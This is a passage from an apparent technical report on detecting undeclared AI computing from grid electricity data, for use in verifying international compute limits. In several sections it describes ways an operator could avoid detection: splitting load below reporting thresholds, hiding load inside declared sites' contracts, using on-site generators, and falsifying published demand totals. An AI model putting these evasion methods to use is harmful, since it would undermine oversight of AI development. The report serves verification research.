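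Dominion's monthly growth rates had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, largely because of weather and the pandemic. If the 53 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be 6.5 / √53 = 0.9 points and the smallest detectable growth rate about 3.2 percent a year, so the observed 3.9 percent would be detectable. If adjacent months had a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable rate would be 5.6 percent, and the observed growth would be too small to detect. The comparison with Dominion's neighbors is therefore better evidence than its own average, because they had similar weather and the same pandemic without the growth.

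Peak demand is a less reliable measure of data-center growth. EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) reports that Dominion's summer peak reached 23,905 MW in 2025, 23 percent above 2019, and that its winter peak reached 25,413 MW in 2025–26, 45 percent above 2019–20. These are increases of about 4,500 MW in summer and 7,900 MW in winter. A constant load would add the same amount to both peaks, so most of the 3,400 MW difference must have other causes, such as colder weather or electric heating. An estimate based only on winter peaks could have overstated data-center growth by several gigawatts.

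As a check, billing data show that annual commercial electricity sales in Virginia rose by nearly 30 million MWh between 2019 and 2025, equivalent to about 3,400 MW of additional average load. EIA attributes the increase largely to data centers, but also to electric vehicles and building electrification.

A rise of 3,400 MW would be detectable against a baseline frozen in 2019 if each year's drift were independent of the last, but not if the drift all went in the same direction. Dominion has a little over 15 percent of PJM's demand, so its average load is roughly 15 GW. If its percentage error is 1.27 times the grid's, as in the earlier zonal example, the one-year detection threshold is about 660 MW. Six years of drift would raise that threshold to about 1,600 MW in the first case and 3,900 MW in the second.

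The day-ahead forecast would not have helped with detection, because 3,400 MW spread evenly over six years is only 1.6 MW a day. If the forecast corrected 10 percent of its error each day, the error would have leveled off at about 16 MW.

An old forecast can also serve as the frozen baseline. E3 (2026), a consultancy, subtracted PJM's 2018 forecast for the Dominion zone from its 2023 forecast to estimate 1.6 GW of unanticipated data-center load, and estimated how that load had affected Dominion's residential rates. This method attributes the whole gap to data centers, which would be a mistake when searching for a hidden load. The assumption may be roughly right here, because Dominion expected in a 2024 filing that its peak would slip from 17,353 MW to 17,280 MW by 2027 without new data centers (Route Fifty, *Under pressure from the SCC, Dominion reveals the true cost*, 2024).

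#### The overnight minimum in Texas

A searcher cannot assume that computing caused all of the 1,876 MW rise in the Texas minimum between January 2025 and January 2026. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, reports that the capacity of data centers operating in ERCOT's territory grew from 5.8 to 9.0 GW between August 2024 and July 2025. Its meter data from 54 sites show average use of 20 to 30 percent of the approved grid connection. Applied to the extra 3.2 GW, those percentages give 640 to 960 MW, a third to a half of the rise in the minimum. This is a rough estimate, because the periods do not match exactly and capacity is not the same as an approved connection.

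Grid Status found that demand in far west Texas had more than doubled in a decade and was nearly flat over the day. Oil and gas production is one possible cause, since extraction and electrification were already raising demand there before cryptocurrency miners left China.

### How PJM adds large loads to its forecast

PJM's long-term model relates demand to weather and the economy, so it can't account for a company's plan to open a 300 MW campus. Utilities therefore submit "large load adjustments", which PJM adds to the model's output. To avoid counting existing data centers twice, PJM first removes their metered load from the historical data.

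Suppose a zone's demand is 10,000 MW, including 2,000 MW of data centers. PJM fits its model to the remaining 8,000 MW. If the model forecasts 8,100 MW for next year and the utility expects its data centers to draw 2,600 MW, the zone's forecast is 10,700 MW. Someone searching for hidden computing could likewise subtract the data centers' metered load and search the rest.

The separation depends on hourly records that PJM does not always have. For 2024 it lacked them for New Jersey's Public Service zone, so it left the existing data centers in the model's data and added only their expected growth. If a searcher then subtracted the zone's full data-center load from demand and compared the result with that model, the residual would be too low. The error could conceal a load as large as the existing data centers.

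In a letter from Dominion to PJM, Blackwell (2026) explains how the utility prepares its adjustment. Dominion has detailed meter data from 2013 onward. It models its seven largest or fastest-growing customers separately and combines the other 45 or so into an eighth group. It tries three statistical models for each of the eight and adds up the forecasts from the best ones to get a high forecast. A model of the whole industry gives a low forecast. Dominion submits the average of the two after checking it against signed contracts.

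Other utilities have less data or different standards. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents household customers, objected in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) that nobody outside the utilities knew what some of them required before counting a project. It calculated that the utilities' requests for 2028 had risen from 19 GW to 32 GW since the previous forecast. Data centers with 32 GW of demand in PJM's territory would cost about $1 trillion, while five leading companies planned to spend $325 billion across the United States in 2025.

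### Why requests exceed demand

Customers typically use much less power than the maximum they request. Data centers connected to Dominion's grid had contracts for 9.8 GW, but their demand peaked at 4 GW in 2025. Contracts came to 47 GW with projects under construction or engineering study included, but the utility forecasts 16.6 GW of demand in 2046.

Texas has a similar gap. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) lists 9,042 MW of large loads with approval to draw power. Their highest combined draw in the latest month was 3,801 MW, or 42 percent of the approved amount. Dominion's share is almost the same, at 41 percent.

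Some of the unused capacity is a reserve for equipment failures and maintenance. Capacity also goes unused because data centers fill up gradually. *Data Center Forecasting*, a presentation published by the state of Indiana, says cloud companies take three to five years to reach full use, while companies that rent space to others take five to seven. Cryptocurrency miners take about a year. Rental companies also compete for the same tenants, so several may request power for computers that only one will house.

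Chernyakhovskiy gives ranges for converting a data center's size into demand. They multiply together:

peak load = computing capacity × utilization × PUE × ratio of peak to average load

| | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Peak-to-average ratio | 1.0 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| Peak load of a site with 100 MW of computing capacity | 44 MW | 105 MW | 211 MW |

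The three factors are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, but someone who knew only the site's capacity could easily be wrong by tens of megawatts.

### How ERCOT adjusts its forecasts

By June 2026, customers had asked to connect about 474 GW of large loads in Texas, some 90 percent of it data centers, according to an ERCOT (2026) presentation to the state senate. That is more than five times the highest load the system had ever served. Most applications are at an early stage. In April, ERCOT (2026) counted 321 GW for which it had no studies and only 5.9 GW that it had observed in operation.

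These requests pushed ERCOT's preliminary peak forecast to 278,003 MW for 2029 and 367,790 MW for 2032. ERCOT said it believed the forecast was too high. A state rule lets it ask regulators for an adjustment based on how many past projects were actually built, as Texas Scorecard reports. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered two methods:

- Scale the forecast by the share of computing loads expected by March 1, 2026 that had really started drawing power.
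- Count only the loads in "Batch Zero", the first group of projects that ERCOT is studying together under new rules.

ERCOT recommended the second, although the figure would not be ready until mid-August. ERCOT (2026) reported in its June newsletter that the wait delayed other planning work, including a reliability assessment.

In an earlier forecast, ERCOT reduced the 208 GW of load that utilities reported for 2030 to 138 GW. The consultancy Ascend Analytics estimates 120 GW in *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth*, assuming delays and a 55 percent success rate.

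Forecasts for 2030 do not affect a search of last year's data, but similar uncertainty affects forecasts for the next season. Chernyakhovskiy assumes that a project under construction has a 95 percent chance of completion. Suppose ten independent 100 MW sites each have that chance of opening before the summer. Their combined load averages 950 MW, with a standard deviation of about 70 MW. A single 1,000 MW campus has the same average but a standard deviation of about 220 MW. The real uncertainty is larger because a delay until autumn affects the summer forecast as much as a cancellation.

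The industry is moving toward large single campuses. Wilson and colleagues put the average operating US data center at roughly 30 to 60 MW, and counted 16 gigawatt-scale sites due to open in 2026 and 2027, with a combined demand of nearly 30 GW. After the summer, a searcher with access to the meters can find out which sites opened and how much power they drew, but this part of the uncertainty remains for anyone limited to published forecasts.

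### Forecasting data centers a day ahead

Once a data center is running, its load is easier to predict than most loads. *Forecasting Data Center Load for Operations* (Markovic, 2025) reports EPRI's tests on a year of data from four British sites. The models used recent load and the calendar, but not weather, and were trained on a moving 180-day window.

Between August and December, average day-ahead errors ranged from 0.5 percent at the steadiest site to 2.9 percent at the most variable. The three machine-learning methods had similar errors. At one site, a simple forecast that repeated recent load had an error of 0.9 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for machine learning. Combining sites improved accuracy further.

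An average error of 2 percent in PJM's forecast for its 8,167 MW of observed data centers would be 163 MW. If this error were independent of PJM's existing hourly error of about 1,730 MW, it would raise the total by only 8 MW, so ordinary variation at data centers hardly affects the noise floor.

Sudden changes can matter more. Markovic shows one load that fell by 58 percent within an hour and another that fell by 68 percent over two hours. At a 1,000 MW campus, a 58 percent drop would remove 580 MW, almost twice the draw of the million computers. A searcher who did not know about the drop might miss a hidden load that started at the same time. The campus's return to normal could then look like a new load.

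Because EPRI's models train on recent load, they would also absorb 50 MW of undisclosed computation at a data center within days or weeks.

### How a 5 percent error compares with the threshold

A 5 percent error in PJM's observed data-center load is 408 MW. That is more than the million computers draw, but only a tenth of the 90-day threshold for the whole grid, which is about 4.0 GW. In the Dominion zone, a 5 percent error is 278 MW, and the 90-day threshold for a zone of 15 GW is roughly 690 MW.

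If 5 percent is the standard deviation of the searcher's uncertainty about declared load, it combines with the other errors in the same way as drift. For PJM, the existing standard error is about 1,110 MW, so

3.61 × √(1,110² + 408²) ≈ 4,270 MW

The table repeats this for different cases. The last two rows assume that data-center load triples while every other source of uncertainty stays the same. Smith and colleagues expect the national total to more than triple between 2024 and 2030.

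| Declared data-center load | Threshold if it is known exactly (MW) | If known to within 1% (MW) | If known to within 5% (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, 8,167 MW | 4,000 | 4,020 | 4,270 |
| Dominion, 5,563 MW | 690 | 720 | 1,220 |
| PJM, tripled | 4,000 | 4,100 | 5,970 |
| Dominion, tripled | 690 | 910 | 3,090 |

Today's data centers add little uncertainty for the grid as a whole. In Dominion, however, which has the most computers, a 5 percent uncertainty raises the detection threshold by more than three quarters, and zonal data lose much of their advantage. Comparing Dominion with its neighbors would not help much, because they do not share its data-center growth.

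Five percent is a reasonable middle value for the error. PJM's forecast, made about half a year before the July peak, was 12 percent too low for Dominion. Hourly meter readings for the same customers should be accurate to well within 5 percent, although missing records can make the zone's total less accurate. Anyone who used the forecast as the baseline would have found 593 MW of unexplained demand in Dominion, all of it from declared loads. This is twice the draw of the million computers.

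### Hidden computing at declared sites

Better records of declared load cannot reveal undisclosed computing inside a declared data center. Dominion's connected customers have contracts for almost 6 GW more than they used at their 2025 peak. Some of that is reserve capacity, but a customer could add 300 MW within its existing contract, and this would look to the utility like a data center filling up as expected. Subtracting the site's metered load would then also remove the undisclosed computing from the residual.

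Growth also makes such an increase less conspicuous. An extra 50 MW needs an explanation at a site that has drawn a steady 100 MW for years, but not at a new campus that has added 50 MW every few months.

On-site power further complicates accounting for grid demand. The IEA estimates that gas generators at data centers could supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. If a declared site starts its own generator and draws 200 MW less from the grid, a hidden load elsewhere could draw that 200 MW without changing total grid demand. An estimate based on the site's computers would miss this substitution, but metering the site's grid connection would reveal it.

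### What reporting rules can reveal

New rules for large customers should improve records of declared load and leave fewer large sites unrecorded. The process described in ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) applies to customers with a peak of at least 75 MW at one site. Texas utilities report customers of 25 MW or more for the long-term forecast. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, is intended to make large connections more transparent. The European Union has required data centers of 500 kW and above to report their energy use since 2024.

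Every rule has a size limit, and whoever runs a hidden computation could stay below it by using more sites.

| Rule | Smallest site covered | Sites needed to keep 300 MW below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's connection process | 75 MW | 5 |
| Texas utilities' reports for the forecast | 25 MW | 13 |
| EIA's proposed annual survey | 1 MW | 301 |
| EU reporting | 500 kW | 601 |

Lower limits therefore force a hidden load into more buildings, with more people and more connections to conceal. EIA's pilot surveys did little to lower the limits because they were voluntary and companies were asked to report on only one data center each, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) pointed out. The annual survey proposed in November would cover far more sites. Its annual totals could correct the level of a one-year baseline, but they would not show whether a data center or a hidden load caused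 a jump in demand in March.

An analyst needs hourly readings to subtract a data center's load hour by hour. Wang and colleagues criticize the European system for collecting periodic totals that are not linked to electricity meters. They propose registering each data center with a direct connection to its meter records, which would provide those readings. They also warn that small data centers inside offices or campuses often share a meter with other users, so neither the utility nor the national statistics can separate their load.

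Utilities can look for unregistered sites themselves. *Large Load Forecasting for Operational Outage Scheduling* (Ghosh, 2026) describes how Dominion sorts transformers by the shape, daily range and variance of their load. In summer, the average range on the study's scale was 13.4 for homes and ordinary businesses and 2.5 for very large data centers. Temperature did little to distinguish the two groups that season, because cooling made demand in both follow the weather closely. Smaller data centers had irregular peaks, mostly in the afternoon, but their range was still just 3.5.

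This method works on transformers that serve mainly one kind of customer. Wang and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguish data centers from other buildings with more than 85 to 90 percent accuracy. Suppose a utility screened 100,000 buildings, 100 of which contained hidden data centers, and the classifier was right about 90 percent of the buildings with data centers and 90 percent of those without. It would find 90 of the data centers and also flag 9,990 ordinary buildings. Inspecting every flagged building would be expensive, but the utility could start with the largest loads and the buildings whose consumption had recently risen.

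## How much computing the threshold represents

An agreement on AI would more likely limit chips or calculations than megawatts, so a detection threshold in megawatts is useful only once it is converted to one of those. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, puts the power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at 700 watts. The rest of the server also draws power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW and 100,000 at about 130 MW, or 1.2 to 1.3 kilowatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use 1 kilowatt. At 1 to 1.3 kilowatts each, 1 GW runs about 770,000 to 1 million H100s. The 90-day threshold for Britain is slightly lower, at 960 MW.

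These figures leave out cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, from a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes that a data center's peak power is 1.2 to 1.4 times that of its computing equipment, which would reduce the range to between 550,000 and 830,000. But data centers rarely run at full power. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of the largest sites at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. At middle values the two corrections almost cancel:

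1.15 kW × 1.3 × 0.7 = 1.05 kW per H100

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) gives a higher figure for server power, roughly double the chip's own. That is 1.4 kilowatts per H100 before cooling, or about 710,000 H100s per gigawatt.

1 GW would power about 3.3 million home computers, each drawing an extra 300 watts. A million of them would draw the same power as 230,000 to 300,000 H100s but do less computing, because home graphics cards perform fewer calculations per watt and exchange data over slow connections. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer hardware out of their analysis. Scher and Thiergart warn that pooled gaming cards would be a major problem for anyone checking an agreement, although they expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice a large attempt to pool them.

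### What 1 GW could calculate

AI researchers measure training in operations, single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) credits the H100 with up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second per watt in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format. At 700 watts that is about 10¹⁵ operations per second. EPRI reports that training typically achieves 30 to 40 percent of the rated speed, so a million H100s would perform about

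1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second

A load at the British threshold could perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations over the 90 days of a search. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the largest training runs of that time at about 10²⁵ operations, so the load could do as much computing as about 270 of them before the searcher had enough data.

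Spreading the chips over many sites would slow training. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, and argue that even if the split raised the cost by 30 percent, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it.

### Rising performance per watt

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so one H100-equivalent needs less power as chips improve. Epoch AI's estimates for the five data centers with the most computing capacity show how far the power per H100-equivalent has fallen. The power figures exclude cooling.

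| Data center | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1.18 million |
| Stargate, Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1.24 million |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 0.79 million |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1.14 million |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1.21 million |

Together they average 1.1 million H100-equivalents per GW, slightly above the range for H100s themselves. The exception is New Carlisle, owned by Amazon, which mainly installs its own chips.

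Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, says that leading chips become roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, enough to double their efficiency in about two years. EPRI gives the same rate for nine widely used chips, with a range of 30 to 60 percent, but 26 percent a year for a broader set of more than 47. Nvidia's B200, which came two years after the H100, was 62 percent more efficient, a gain of 27 percent a year.

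Records for whole data centers support the faster rate. The most computing at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the most power at one site has doubled every ten months. Computing per watt at the record sites has therefore grown by a factor of

2^(12/7) / 2^(12/10) ≈ 1.43

a year. Only a few sites have held either record, so this is a rough check.

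The next table starts from 1.1 million H100-equivalents per GW and applies both rates to a threshold that stays at 1 GW.

| Year | Computing under 1 GW at 26% a year | Computing under 1 GW at 40% a year | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 91 MW |
| 2028 | 1.7 million | 2.2 million | 46 MW |
| 2031 | 3.5 million | 5.9 million | 17 MW |

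At the faster rate, a searcher would have to lower the threshold by 29 percent a year to keep the same amount of computing detectable. Because of drift, a longer search would not achieve that.

These projections assume that hidden sites can obtain the latest chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement could prevent this by tracking every new AI chip, since one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. Hidden sites would then have to keep using older hardware, but training methods would still improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, and an undetected load could train more capable systems every year without adding chips.

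### Limits in proposed agreements

Several proposed AI agreements would limit or monitor computing, and someone would have to check that countries complied. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, found power monitoring in five, and listed the numerical limits. The draft treaty would monitor clusters above 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a license for systems above 10¹⁷ operations per second and ban those above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set both limits ten times higher.

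| Limit | H100s at the limit | Power before cooling | Systems of this size in 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 16 | 16–21 kW | 48,000–62,500 |
| Miotti and colleagues, license | 100 | 100–130 kW | 7,700–10,000 |
| Aguirre, license | 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | 770–1,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10,000 | 10–13 MW | 77–100 |
| Aguirre, ban | 100,000 | 100–130 MW | 8–10 |

All of the limits are far below a threshold near 1 GW. The table uses 16-bit operations. If a limit counted 8-bit operations, which the H100 performs twice as fast, it would correspond to half as many chips and half as much power.

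Under favorable conditions, zonal data could reveal a single system at the highest proposed limit. In a 5 GW zone known in advance, comparing the zone with others lowers the detection threshold to about 150 MW, and using only night hours lowers it to about 90 MW. A system at the limit of Aguirre's proposed ban would draw about that much. One at the limit of Miotti and colleagues' ban would draw 10 to 13 MW, which is far too little to detect this way.

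Limits on the total operations in a training run are even harder to check with power data, because a small system can reach the same total by running longer. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. At 35 percent of rated speed, 91 H100s would reach that total in a year while drawing only 91 to 118 kilowatts. Aguirre would ban runs above 10²⁷ operations, as would Miotti and colleagues. Reaching that total in a year would take a thousand times as many chips, drawing about 90 to 120 megawatts.

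### Which electricity data the proposals assume

Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among the methods a country could use without another's permission. The data could come from grid records obtained through espionage or from devices that measure activity on the grid. If an analyst knew how much energy reached a data center, it should be possible to estimate the calculations performed there. Take a 10 MW site with 10,000 H100s that trains a model for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds:

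10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 2.6 million ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The same energy could also have gone into mining cryptocurrency instead of AI training. Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected exaggeration where the two disagreed. This is a closer precedent for searching demand totals for hidden computing, which also involves comparing a national figure with what other data predict. But a discrepancy of one percentage point would matter a great deal in a growth rate, while a hidden load must create a discrepancy of about 3.5 percent of demand to be detected in a one-year search.

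Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use would expose hidden data centers if the chips were spread out. They consider sites individually, and note that 5,000 H100s draw about as much power as 5,500 American homes, too little to be a useful sign. The 20 sites in their example would together draw 120 MW, an eighth of the British threshold. They recommend monitoring both chips and data-center construction, but expect monitoring the chips to be more informative.

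Koopmanschap and Barten assume access to records of individual customers, which requires the utilities' cooperation. An analyst would look for a large load that hardly varies over the day. Under the draft treaty, unusually high power use at a facility would lead to an in-person inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting power meters inside known data centers to check whether the declared computing accounts for the electricity used. It treats the search for hidden sites as a separate task.

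Of these data, only Wasil and colleagues' grid records could include regional demand totals. A determined operator could also weaken any of these methods by concealing a site's power use.

### One 10 MW site in two kinds of data

A computing site that draws a constant 10 MW uses 7,200 MWh in a 30-day month, about as much as 9,500 of the Californian homes. An analyst can find this very large account in a utility's records without a forecast, but it is difficult to tell apart from other large customers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and point out that smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. The United States had 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

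A list of that length is still short enough to inspect. At 1 MW, it would also include large hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. At 100 kW, which is about what 100 H100s draw, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are millions of comparable American customers, so the load no longer stands out.

Adding the same 10 MW to Britain's total demand would raise the chance of an alarm in a 90-day test from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. Reaching the British threshold would take about 100 such sites, and reaching PJM's would take about 400. Even then, inspectors could not tell from the alarm which buildings to visit.

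Satellite images can help with the inspection list. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. A building that looks ordinary from above may still have an unusual electricity account, so they recommend combining satellite images with electricity accounts.

### Demand totals as an upper bound

System-level data are most useful for setting an upper limit on how much hidden computing is plausible. In the United States and Europe the data are already public, and a searcher can use them without inspectors or access to customers' accounts. Total demand also includes every computing site that draws power from the grid, whatever its size or type of chip.

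If a 90-day test in Britain gives no alarm, a new hidden load of 960 MW is unlikely, because a load that large would trigger an alarm 90 percent of the time. Epoch AI estimates that a new data center costs $38 billion per GW, so the result would be evidence against a hidden project costing about $36 billion.

This bound is much tighter on small grids. The table applies the one-year threshold of 3.5 percent to four grids of different sizes. The American average load is calculated from Smith and colleagues' estimate of data-center electricity use in 2024.

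| Area | Average load (GW) | One-year threshold (GW) | H100s before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 2021 | 13.0 | 0.46 | 350,000–460,000 |
| Britain | 26.4 | 0.92 | 710,000–920,000 |
| PJM | 110.1 | 3.9 | 3.0–3.9 million |
| United States | 466 | 16.3 | 12.5–16.3 million |

Total US electricity demand cannot rule out a hidden load of 16 GW, so the national bound is almost useless for detecting hidden AI computing. The five largest chip designers had shipped only about 20 million AI chips worldwide by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. All the AI chips sold by then would need about 30 GW at full power, including cooling, so 16 GW could run about half of them.

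Sales records can give a tighter bound. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think much of the remainder is also traceable, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. If those were H100s, they would draw 1 to 1.3 GW. Sales records therefore put roughly the same limit on hidden AI chips worldwide as demand data can put on them in Britain alone. Unlike the demand total, however, sales records don't cover home computers.

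The electricity test puts an upper limit only on load added since the baseline's data ended, so it misses computing that was already running by then. Sales records can include older chips, but they don't show whether anyone has switched them on.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought AI chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. At 1 to 1.3 kilowatts each, 660,000 would draw 660 to 860 MW, and 1.6 million would draw at most 2.1 GW. Both loads would be below the threshold on a grid the size of PJM's, and China's total demand is far larger than PJM's.

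### Support for other evidence

Demand data can also help inspectors judge a specific report. Suppose an informant describes a new 960 MW computation in Britain, and inspectors think the report is as likely to be true as false. If the 90-day test gives no alarm, the probability falls from 50 percent to

0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 9 percent

An alarm would raise the probability to about 99 percent if the only other explanations were random error and the drift already allowed for. An undeclared factory could also cause an alarm, so inspectors would still have to visit the site. But if the informant described a 100 MW computation and there was no alarm, the probability would remain just below 50 percent. The test can provide evidence against reports of very large computations but is almost no use for checking reports of smaller ones.

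A report that gives a place and a start date also lowers the threshold, so demand data are more useful for checking a suspicion raised by other evidence than for searching generally.

### Missing or false demand data

The country under suspicion may control the electricity figures. Outside the United States and Europe, a government may release only annual totals, which don't show when a load started or how it varies over the day. The draft treaty describes electricity data as less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier to share. That seems more plausible for regional totals than for customer records, which can reveal what a particular factory or military base is doing.

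A government could also publish false totals. To remove a constant 1 GW from Britain's figures, it would have to lower them by about 3.8 percent. The false demand figures would disagree with the output figures for power plants unless the government changed those too. Neighboring countries meter the lines that cross the border, and outsiders can estimate fuel use, but anyone using this information would need to know total generation to within a few percent to notice the change.

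Demand data published before an agreement are harder to falsify because outsiders may already have copies. These data can supply the frozen baseline, but later readings would still have to come from the government. If the government stopped publishing readings after signing, a searcher could no longer run the test, but inspectors would have a reason to ask for access to the grid's own meters.
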